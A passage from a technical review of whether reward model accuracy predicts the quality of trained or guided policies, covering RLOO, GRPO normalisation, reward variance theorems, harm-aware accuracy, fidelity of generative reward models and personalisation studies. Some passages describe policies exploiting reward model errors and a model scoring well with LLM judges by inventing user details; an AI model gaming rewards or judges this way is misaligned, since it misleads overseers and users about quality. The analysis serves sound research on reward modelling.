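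Implicit accuracy predicts win rate poorly, probably because it depends only on responses already in the dataset. DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely. If the chosen response becomes half as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the pair counts as correct. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse than either. The win rate depends on which responses gain that probability, but implicit accuracy doesn't measure this.

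### A larger test with four policies

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the most thorough recent test, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used each of 13 reward models to train four policies (two Llama, one OLMo and one Qwen), with three runs per combination. They chose reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, which reduces the problem of range restriction. They trained with RLOO, which is related to PPO but needs less compute.

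A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward, both for labelling the better response in each test pair and for measuring how much each policy improved. The test pairs came from the training prompts. These choices should make accuracy a better predictor of improvement, but the Spearman correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 for every policy and was sometimes negative. The results were similar when accuracy was measured on RewardBench 2, and when a GPT model judged the policies.

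Wen and colleagues, who also used a reward model as the ground truth, had found a Spearman correlation of 0.61 for PPO. Their reward models differed mainly in label noise, while Shang and colleagues used a diverse set. Mismatched base models may have further weakened the correlation in Shang and colleagues' study, since no reward model could share a base with all four policies. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation has a standard error of about 0.29 if the rankings are unrelated, so the result for any single policy is uncertain.

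Shang and colleagues also measured the cost of choosing by accuracy, which they call *regret*:

$$\text{regret} = 100 \times \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}}$$

$R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest improvement in true reward that any of the reward models achieved, and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the improvement from the most accurate one. If these are 0.50 and 0.40, the regret is 20. Regret is more useful than tau for choosing a method because it measures how much improvement is lost by choosing the wrong one. On a plateau like Malik and colleagues', tau can be negative while regret stays small.

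They propose *harm-aware accuracy*, which leaves out some ranking errors. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt earn an average reward of 0.5, and the reward model gives the chosen response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the rejected response scores below the policy's average and training is unlikely to make it more common. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with improvement and led to lower regret, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

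Smaller tests from October 2026 gave mixed results. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), the more accurate of two reward models trained the better search agent. An independent judge gave one of the top three labels to 40% of that agent's attempts, about ten percentage points more than for the other agent. But with only two reward models, the more accurate one would train the better agent half the time by chance.

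*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that which reward model produces the better policy can depend on when policy training stops. It compared policies trained with an off-the-shelf reward model and with a version that had received extra training. When the reward models reasoned before judging, the policy trained with the extra-trained version peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf version. In a separate comparison of checkpoints from a reward model's training, the most accurate checkpoint wasn't necessarily the best for training a policy.

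### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A *generative reward model* writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, so researchers can check whether those reasons are sound. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made this check after two such models with nearly equal accuracy produced very different policies.

Lai and colleagues used two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train separate Qwen3-8B policies under the same conditions. The reward models had similar accuracy. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and 65.2% on Frick and colleagues' preference data, while RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

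The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often chose the better response for a bad reason. In their example, a user says their presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. A reward model that prefers the first response for its bullet points ranks the pair correctly, but a policy trained on such judgments may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

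The test of a reward model's reasons used Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation for each pair of responses, based on the known label or on human reviewers' comments. Gemini then picked out the decisive points in the reference and checked whether the reward model's reasons included them. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 59% failed the check, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The *fidelity score*, the share of all verdicts that are correct and pass the check, was 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

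Lai and colleagues then correlated accuracy and fidelity with the average performance of policies trained by seven reward models, including several of their own. The fidelity score did far better. However, the collapsed policy has a large effect on this comparison. The table shows the published Pearson correlations next to ones calculated from their results without RRM-32B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
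|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Frick and colleagues' data | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Without RRM-32B, accuracy predicts performance reasonably well, and fidelity's advantage is much smaller. RRM-32B shouldn't simply be left out, because detecting a reward model like it in advance would be very valuable. But its failure also prompted the new measure, so it can't count as independent confirmation that the measure works. A convincing test would use the fidelity score to predict a new collapse.

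Among the six remaining models, there is a case where accuracy predicted the training outcome better than fidelity did. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further, rewarding only correct verdicts. Its accuracy rose on all three benchmarks and its fidelity score fell, but the policy trained with it scored slightly higher than before (59.4 vs. 59.1). When they also required the model's reasons to pass a check, accuracy and fidelity both rose, and the policy reached 61.7, the best result in the study. The smaller differences are somewhat uncertain because there was only one run per reward model.

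The check depends heavily on Gemini's explanations. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid reasons, so a sound explanation could fail because it differs from the reference. Gemini 3 Pro's own reasons failed in only 2–6% of its correct verdicts, the lowest rates of any model tested, perhaps partly because they were compared with Gemini's explanations.

Using the check for personalisation would be harder still, because most personalised reward models output only a number, with no reasons to examine. The reference would also have to include why this particular user preferred a response, which ordinary preference pairs don't record.

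## Policy gradient training: why a more accurate reward model can teach less

PPO and RLOO are *policy gradient* methods. They move the policy's parameters in the direction that raises its average reward fastest, and the size of each move depends on how far apart the rewards are. A reward model that ranks every response correctly can therefore still train a policy very slowly if it gives them all nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues proved this and showed it in experiments. This is one explanation for the weak link between accuracy and training outcomes.

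### A worked example

Suppose a policy has three possible outputs for a prompt and produces each of them a third of the time. Two reward models score them as follows:

| Output | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Middling | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Best | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

Model A orders all three pairs correctly. Model B swaps the lower two, so it is right on only two pairs out of three.

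The policy has a number $\theta_i$ for each output, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$. Policy gradient training changes each logit at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the output's reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. Outputs with above-average rewards become more likely. If $g_i$ is the true reward and $\bar g$ its average, the true reward rises at the rate

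$$\frac{d\bar g}{dt} = \sum_i p_i^2\,(g_i - \bar g)(r_i - \bar r)$$

Model A's rewards differ from their average by −0.01, 0 and 0.01, which gives a rate of 0.0011. Model B's differ by −0.07, −0.47 and 0.53, which gives a rate of 0.0385. Model B, though less accurate, therefore raises the true reward about 35 times faster at first.

Both reward models rank the best output highest, so with enough training either would lead the policy to it if reward were the only objective. The usual objective also penalises drift from the starting policy. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.05, the value Razin and colleagues used, the optimal policy under model A produces the best output only 40% of the time. That policy's average true reward is 0.53, barely above the initial 0.47, while the optimal policy under model B averages almost exactly 1. Small gaps between rewards can therefore limit the final result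 as well as the speed of training.

Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. If the policy samples two outputs, the one model A picks has an average true reward of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the one model B picks. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, whatever the size of the gaps between its scores.

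### What the theorems assume

*Reward variance* measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the outputs that a policy actually produces:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Reward variance equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two randomly sampled outputs. In the example, it is 0.00007 for model A and 0.17 for model B.

The main theorem sets a minimum on the training time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether one measures the true reward or the reward model's own:

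$$t \;\geq\; \frac{C}{\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{1/3}}$$

The constant $C$ depends on factors such as the maximum output length and how strongly the policy's logits respond to changes in its parameters. If every gap shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the variance shrinks by a factor of a million and the minimum time grows 100-fold. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small at the start and also keeps it from changing fast. The second result is needed because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly once training began.

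This theorem covers ordinary language models that write one token at a time, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses.

A further theorem compares reward models directly, but relies on the much stronger assumption that every complete output has its own logit, as in the example. What the policy learns about one output therefore doesn't carry over to similar ones. Under this assumption, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate one gives a single good output a much higher reward than the rest and orders nearly all the others wrongly. Razin and colleagues also show that fast and slow reward models exist at almost any level of accuracy. These results don't establish how common such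 reward models are in practice.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may score two kinds of response very differently, but if a policy writes only one kind, the rewards it receives will be nearly constant. The best reward model for one policy can therefore be a poor choice for another.

### The experiment with a flattened reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. They used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose preference pairs came from the policy instead of from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For a sixth, they took the true reward and shrank its scores 1,000-fold on half of the prompts. This kept every ranking correct but left almost no gap between the scores of different responses to those prompts.

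| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Place by gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3rd |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2nd |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1st |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4th |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6th |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5th |

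In the first epoch, which covered half of the training prompts, the flattened reward produced less improvement than four reward models that were right on only 62–66% of the policy's outputs, even though it was perfectly accurate. This ranking is inferred from the published rank correlations, which fit only one order of the six models.

In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models beat training on the unmodified true reward. Part of this lead comes from how the experiment scaled the rewards, which gave each reward model's scores a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 outputs to 500 prompts. Only about a quarter of the true reward's variation (a variance of 0.256) was between responses to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts and didn't help the policy choose between responses.

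The imperfect reward models' lead also didn't last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit their errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models generally reached a given true reward while drifting less from the starting policy.

Across six reward models, reward variance had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the gain in true reward, compared with 0.20 for accuracy on the policy's outputs. The difference comes entirely from one artificial model. The five trained models rank in the same order on these two measures, so both correlations are 0.60 among them. Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses predicted the gain poorly even among those five, with a correlation of −0.30.

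The repeats give a less clear advantage to variance. These are the Spearman correlations with the gain in true reward, where the last column averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of response:

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
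| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1B, different reward scaling | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Accuracy on the policy's outputs is a better predictor than variance in three of the five experiments. Each experiment has only six reward models, so even a correlation of 0.83 falls just short of the 0.89 needed for significance at the 5% level. The combined measure is the most consistent, which makes sense because variance affects how fast the policy moves and accuracy affects whether it moves in a useful direction.

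A separate test used four public reward models to train six policies from the Pythia and Llama families. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, but it never produced the largest gain in true reward, and for four of the six it produced the smallest. It was also the least accurate on the policies' outputs. For three policies, the reward model with the highest accuracy on those outputs gave the largest gain, and for a fourth, the reward model that gave the largest gain tied for the highest accuracy. Among these four reward models, accuracy on the policy's own outputs was a much better basis for choosing than variance.

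### Can normalising the rewards fix it?

One could object that model A's only problem is scale, because multiplying its rewards by 50 would make its highest and lowest scores as far apart as the highest and lowest true rewards.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular relative of PPO, does something similar for every prompt. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size. In the worked example, the standard deviation is 0.008 for model A and 0.41 for model B. After the division, training with model A, the more accurate model, raises the true reward about 1.45 times as fast as training with model B.

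*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so each update depends on which response scored higher and not by how much. Accuracy uses the same information, but the update compares the policy's own responses.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which would also undo the flattening in the main experiment almost exactly, because shrinking all of a prompt's rewards by the same factor shrinks their standard deviation equally. Razin and colleagues scaled each reward model by a single number for all prompts, which can't restore the gaps on just the flattened half. They ran GRPO too, but report those results only for the public reward models. Their finding that a reward model with a perfect ranking can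 train a model badly therefore depends on using an algorithm without this division.

Normalisation is less helpful when a reward model gives similar scores because it can't distinguish the responses. Suppose irrelevant details of wording shift model A's scores by 0.02. Dividing by 0.008 turns this error into a shift of about 2.4, which is larger than the normalised gap between the middling output and the best one. Under model B, the same error would become a shift of only 0.05.

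*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this problem. If other factors stay the same, the minimum noise in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. In experiments with a Bradley-Terry reward model, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the policy's responses. The division made little difference on maths problems, where the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant also amplifies noise, and it didn't change the overall pattern in preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues.

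Normalising therefore works for a reward model like A, whose small gaps are reliable. If the gaps are small compared with the errors, normalising mostly makes the errors bigger, and it is better to use a reward model that separates good responses from bad ones more clearly.

### Errors that help training

Besides gap size, accuracy leaves out which errors a reward model makes. In the GRPO runs on Pythia-1B, two public reward models were each right on 70.0% of the policy's outputs, but training with one raised the true reward by 0.131 and training with the other raised it by 0.067. Shang and colleagues worked out which errors matter.

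One of their simulations has five outputs. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the other three have −1 each. At the start, the policy produces the best output 5% of the time and the mediocre one 50% of the time, so its average reward is 0. By the logit formula above, the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The mediocre output gains so much faster that the best one becomes less likely at first. The policy soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, so it rarely samples the best one to learn from.

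Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The policy's average reward drops to −0.9, so the best output's logit rises at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 while all the others fall, and the policy moves straight to the best output. This reward model correctly ranks only four of the seven pairs that differ in true reward, yet it trains the policy faster than the true reward does. Shang and colleagues proved that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

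Choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would also have been a mistake here. The initial variance is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the faster one. The true reward's variance collapses later, once the policy produces little except the mediocre output.

They classify errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output gets the highest reward | Harmful, because the policy learns to produce it |
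| A bad but likely output gets a middling reward | Harmful, because training can stall on it |
| An output gets a wrong reward that is below the policy's average | Benign, unless it is the best output |
| An output that the policy almost never produces gets a wrong reward | Benign |
| A mediocre but likely output gets a low reward | Can be beneficial |

The proofs cover a single prompt and a simplified policy, and the main proof assumes that the outputs have nothing in common. If the best and mediocre outputs are similar, rewarding the mediocre one can also make the best one more likely. When they are extremely similar, the policy may even need that reward to reach the best output. A language model's good and mediocre answers often share most of their content, so a low reward for mediocre answers could easily harm training.

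An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B shows both the benefit and the risk of withholding partial credit. Each prompt had two formatting constraints, one much easier for the policy to satisfy. When the policy earned half a point for each constraint, it could get stuck satisfying only the easier one. When it earned a point only for satisfying both, it learned both in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest.

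### Harm-aware accuracy and the 13 reward models

Harm-aware accuracy uses this classification to forgive some ranking errors. Formally, it counts a pair as correct if

$$r(x,y_l) < \max\big\{\,r(x,y_w),\; \bar r(x)\,\big\}$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\bar r(x)$ the average reward of ten responses sampled from the policy. The measure needs samples from the policy, but they cost little compared with a training run.

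The table gives Spearman correlations and regret (the share of the possible improvement lost), calculated from the scores that Shang and colleagues published for their 13 reward models. The last column shows the regret from choosing the middle-ranked model.

| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, accuracy | Regret, harm-aware | Regret, middle-ranked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
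| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% | 2% |

The most accurate of the 13 reward models did about as well as the middle-ranked one. It was right on 86.4% of pairs but ranked only sixth, tenth, seventh and ninth on the four policies. Regret is low for Qwen mainly because 11 of the models produced similar improvements.

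The reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy was the best one for both Llama policies, but it led the runner-up on that measure by only two prompts out of 500 for the 3B model and four for the 1B model. For OLMo, the same reward model had the highest harm-aware accuracy by one prompt, but it came eleventh. For Qwen, the two kinds of accuracy were nearly identical, because rejected responses seldom scored below the policy's average. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help either.

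Neither ordinary nor harm-aware accuracy predicted the worst failures. InternLM2-1.8B had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8%. Its harm-aware accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B was 85.0%, close to the middle of the group. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest improvement on OLMo, but on Llama-3.2-1B it lowered the true reward by 1.95, while the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT judge preferred the resulting Llama policy to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons. InternLM2-1.8B also came last in accuracy on Personalized RewardBench but second in both downstream tests, so its effect seems to depend heavily on the policy.

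Accuracy on RewardBench 2, with labels from ArmoRM, was an even worse predictor. The reward model that scored highest on that test had a regret of 24–28% on three of the policies and 6% on Qwen, and it came last on OLMo. Shang and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to how well any measure based only on rankings can do, because rankings carry limited information about the true reward.

### Training on personal rewards

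These results can't explain the weak correlations on TL;DR, PRISM or Pref-LaMP, because Rezk and colleagues steered the policy without training it. Training a separate policy for each user is also rare because it is expensive.

Reward variance matters more when many users share one trained policy that reads a description of each user. Suppose one user's reward model scores a formal and a casual response 0.1 apart, and another's scores them 1 apart. Without normalisation, the second user's preference has ten times the effect on the policy. Dividing rewards by their spread within each prompt would remove this imbalance, but it would also amplify noise on prompts where a user has no real preference.

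*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) instead divides by the spread of all past rewards for users with similar preferences. This puts rewards from different groups of users on the same scale, while prompts on which a group's rewards barely differ still produce small updates. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) also argues that standard GRPO is biased when users' preferences differ. Its method compares each reward with a baseline built from similar users and the user's own history.

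Personalised rewards could also have an advantage over global ones in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards. If 95% of people prefer one response, the fitted gap is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$. If 55% do, it is 0.2, even if every individual has a strong preference. A global reward model therefore gives the policy the weakest training signal where users disagree. A personalised one could give each user a gap of 2.9, in opposite directions for people with opposite tastes.

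Whether this happens in practice is unknown, because Razin's and Shang's experiments both used a single general reward as the truth for everyone. A personalised reward model fitted to a dozen labels may also produce large gaps by mistake. The high variance would then move the policy quickly towards something the user doesn't want, much as RM-Gemma-2B did with general preferences.

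## Choosing a personalisation method when accuracy is a weak guide

Tau describes how well accuracy ranks a whole list of methods, but a team building a product will deploy only one of them. The team mainly needs to know how much quality it would lose by picking the method with the most accurate reward model. The regret that Shang and colleagues calculated for training runs works for any use of a reward:

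$$\text{selection regret} = Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{chosen}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{best}}$ is the downstream performance of the best available method and $Q_{\text{chosen}}$ is that of the chosen method. Shang and colleagues measured the regret as a percentage of the best method's improvement over the unmodified policy.

### The same tau with a small or a large loss

In this invented example, the unmodified policy scores 40.0 in both cases:

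| Method | Reward model accuracy | Quality, case 1 | Quality, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 45.7 | 41.0 |
| B | 79% | 45.9 | 44.5 |
| C | 73% | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| D | 68% | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| E | 62% | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The five methods have the same quality ranking in both cases, with five concordant and five discordant pairs, so tau is zero both times. Picking A loses 0.3 points in case 1, or 5% of the possible improvement. In case 2 it loses 5 points, or 83%, which is worse than the 52% that a random pick would lose on average. A team should take whichever method is cheapest to run in case 1, but test all five in case 2.

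Pref-LaMP provides a real example. With the 7B policy, Global RM and LoRe-Alt tie for the highest reward model accuracy, at 84.96%. The regrets below, in ROUGE-1 points, come from the averages that Rezk and colleagues published:

| Way of choosing | Method chosen | ROUGE-1 | Regret, reward methods only | Regret, in-context learning included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | Global RM | 45.96 | 0.01 | 2.94 |
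| Reward model accuracy | LoRe-Alt | 41.07 | 4.90 | 7.83 |
| Policy accuracy | Global RM-v2 | 38.91 | 7.06 | 9.99 |
| No reward | Unguided policy | 45.46 | 0.51 | 3.44 |

Reward model accuracy can't distinguish between the two tied methods, although one is almost the best reward method and the other does worse than no guidance. Choosing by policy accuracy would have been even worse. Even Global RM, the better of the two tied methods, misses 85% of the possible improvement when in-context learning with retrieval is an option. Reward model accuracy can't identify that option because in-context learning has no reward model to test.

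Measured regret tends to be too high, because the best score in a comparison is usually a lucky one. Suppose eight methods are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.3 points. The top score will be about 0.4 points above the average by luck, so a typical pick appears to have a regret of 0.4 points when its true regret is zero. Evaluators can avoid this by finding the best method on half of the users and measuring regret on the other half.

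### Three kinds of advice

Rezk and colleagues want researchers to test what the policy writes, at several policy sizes, and to compare it with in-context learning. The Pref-LaMP table is a strong argument for this. Two reward models with identical accuracy led to titles that scored almost five points apart, and researchers could only have found that gap by generating titles.

Ma and colleagues would keep the accuracy test but improve the pairs. Their best argument is that every team has to repeat a direct test for every candidate, while all teams can share one good benchmark. Better pairs are also the obvious fix if accuracy on Pref-LaMP mostly reflects matching titles to abstracts. Choosing by average accuracy on their benchmark would have given zero regret in both downstream tests, although with six reward models this could easily be luck.

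Malik and colleagues treat a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. They therefore advise copying a strong reward model's training recipe, including its preference data and training settings, instead of using the finished model. Some of the useful settings are unconventional. For example, eight of the 18 best reward models they trained made two passes through the data, whereas the usual practice is to stop after one to avoid overfitting.

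However, a recipe may lose its advantage on a new base model. Ma and colleagues trained the same methods on two Llama models and tested them without user profiles. On lifestyle questions, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model beat VPL by 14.5 points with the 3B base (71.2% vs. 56.7%), but VPL won by 9.8 points with the 8B base (67.3% vs. 57.5%). A team that copies a recipe should therefore measure its accuracy again on their own base model, and the best method in a comparison that uses only one base model may not be the best on others.

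Accuracy is easy enough to measure that it is worth using to rule out very poor reward models. For the final choice, the evidence supports Rezk and colleagues' advice, at least when few enough methods remain to test directly.

### How many methods a study needs

Researchers who want to know whether accuracy predicts performance in general still need a correlation, and for that they need many more methods than most studies include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true tau at the usual 5% level, a study needs roughly

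$$\frac{\tau}{\text{SE}(\tau)} \geq 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance test and 0.84 from the 80% requirement. Putting in the standard error for unrelated rankings gives these numbers:

| True tau | Chance that the more accurate method is better | Methods needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 91 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 43 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 18 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 10 |

The number of methods needed to detect a tau of 0.3 falls to about 40 after allowing for the slightly smaller scatter when the rankings are related. With eight methods, as on TL;DR and PRISM, a study would detect a true tau of 0.3 only about one time in ten.

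The calculation assumes that the methods are independent. Forty copies of LoRe with different random seeds would mostly show how much LoRe's results vary between seeds. A better set of methods would differ in architecture, base model and training data. Researchers would then need to check for effects, such as the base-model mismatch, that can hide a relationship that exists within each group.

Best-of-N makes such a study practical because all the reward models can choose from the same pool of responses. Malik and colleagues could therefore test 113 reward models this way but only 17 with PPO. Shang and colleagues needed 156 training runs to test 13 reward models on four policies, three times each, and still had only 13 data points per policy.

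A team choosing among five methods needs enough users to tell them apart, but it doesn't need to estimate tau. If users prefer method A's response to method B's 60% of the time, about 195 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the same chance requires about 780 comparisons.

Several comparisons from the same person count for less, because that person's tastes affect all of them. If each user makes $m$ comparisons and the correlation between two comparisons from the same user is $c$, the effective number is

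$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,c}$$

If 40 users each make 20 comparisons, and answers from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the 800 comparisons are about as informative as 276 independent ones. Recruiting more users is therefore usually better than asking the same users for more answers.

### What translation and summarisation researchers learned

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have long used automatic metrics in place of human judgement, and they had the same difficulties with comparing few systems and with small differences between systems.

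*Tangled up in BLEU* found that a couple of unusual translation systems can create a correlation. The metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across 22 English–German systems, but it fell to −0.01 when two outliers were removed. Outliers can also hide a relationship. On Gujarati–English, removing one system changed YiSi-2's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82.

The paper recommends identifying outliers by their human scores alone. It removes any system whose distance from the median human score, divided by a robust estimate of the spread, is above 2.5. It ignores the metric's score because a system that people rate as ordinary but the metric scores very low is evidence of a bad metric. For reward models, the equivalent is to look for outliers in downstream performance and keep any model whose accuracy alone is surprising. Reporting the correlation with and without the outliers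 would be sensible, since even the Gujarati–English outlier showed a real error by the metric.

*Tangled up in BLEU* also measured how often a given difference in metric score between two systems matched a difference in quality that people could see. Even among pairs 3 to 5 BLEU points apart, people judged about a quarter to be similar in quality. A table of these rates is more useful than a correlation to someone comparing two methods whose scores differ by a known amount.

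The 7B results on Pref-LaMP include 12 pairs of methods in which one reward model is 17 to 20 points more accurate than the other. The more accurate one led to a higher ROUGE-1 score in only two of these pairs. The pairs involve just seven methods, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful, but they give no reason to trust even a large lead in accuracy on that benchmark.

Deutsch and colleagues surveyed summarisation papers and found an average reported improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1, which is within the range where ROUGE hardly agreed with human ratings. Global RM, LoRe and MPU-Avg improve on the unguided 7B policy by the same amount. The evidence comes from news summaries rather than titles, but it is still a reason not to treat such a gain as a real improvement until users have confirmed it. In-context learning gains 3.4 points, which is well above that range.

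Deutsch and colleagues also recommend computing automatic metrics on all the available data, even if people can rate only a small part of it. Scoring the systems on the full test set of 11,490 articles, instead of the 100 with human ratings, narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by 51% on one dataset and 16% on another. Reward model accuracy also takes little effort to compute, so there is little reason to measure it on a small sample. Human ratings are expensive, and they suggest using them for direct comparisons between systems of similar quality.

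### Studies with real users

Developers can avoid guessing what people want by using text those people wrote or by asking them directly, but few researchers ask. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) examined 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a major language technology conference. All 31 used offline tests, 17 used language models as judges, and only two included studies with real end users.

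Balepur and colleagues built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a user selects, suggests ways of tailoring a report, and then writes it. In the offline test, a language model judge with access to simulated users' papers rated the personalised suggestions better than generic ones 91–95% of the time. But in a pilot with five computer science students, participants liked personalised and generic suggestions about equally often. All five still preferred the personalised reports to generic ones, so the judge's error concerned the suggestions, not personalisation as a whole.

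They then interviewed 21 users for 90 minutes each. The users were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, suggestions and reports, but identified nine kinds of error that the offline tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated their expertise. Language model judges never predicted the users' ratings better than always giving the most common answer would. That baseline is hard to beat when most ratings are positive, so the judges' predictions may have contained some information, but they didn't help find the outputs that users disliked.

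*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used conversations from 50 real chatbot users and collected 1,101 human judgements of personalised responses. People judged the personalised response to be no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while language model judges gave inflated scores. Scores from reward models trained on the human ratings correlated only modestly with those ratings. The conversations came from existing datasets and recruited annotators judged the responses, so the study shows what other people think would suit a user. The users themselves might have noticed benefits that the annotators missed.

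The scores may be inflated partly because judges reward the appearance of personalisation. *APM* (2026) told a language model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about them. A judge that also had no information about the user gave the model 8.9 out of 10 for personalisation, an increase of 369%. A method could therefore score well on such a test by adding invented details about the user, such as "since you enjoy hiking", to every answer.

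Some judges do agree with people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students made 419 comparisons between responses, and a language model judge agreed with the majority 90% of the time. But the students and the judge read the same user profiles, so their agreement shows that the judge can apply a written profile much as another reader would. This is useful for checking whether a response follows the profile, but it doesn't show that the profile is right or that the user would be pleased.

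### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure uses accuracy to shorten the list and downstream tests to make the choice:

1. Train each candidate reward model from the policy's own base model, with at least three random seeds. Measure its accuracy on all the held-out pairs and drop it if the result is indistinguishable from 50%.
2. Add baselines that need no personal reward: the unguided policy, a global reward model, and in-context learning with retrieved examples. Also try in-context learning with another user's examples, to see how much of the gain is personal.
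3. Run every remaining method exactly as it will run in the product, with the same policy, decoding method and response length. Tune each one equally hard, on users who won't appear in the final test.
4. Score the results against text that the users wrote, or let the users compare responses without knowing which method produced them.
5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling users, and look at the results for individual users as well as the average.
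6. Test the winner once more on new users, and choose the simpler method if the difference is too small to matter.

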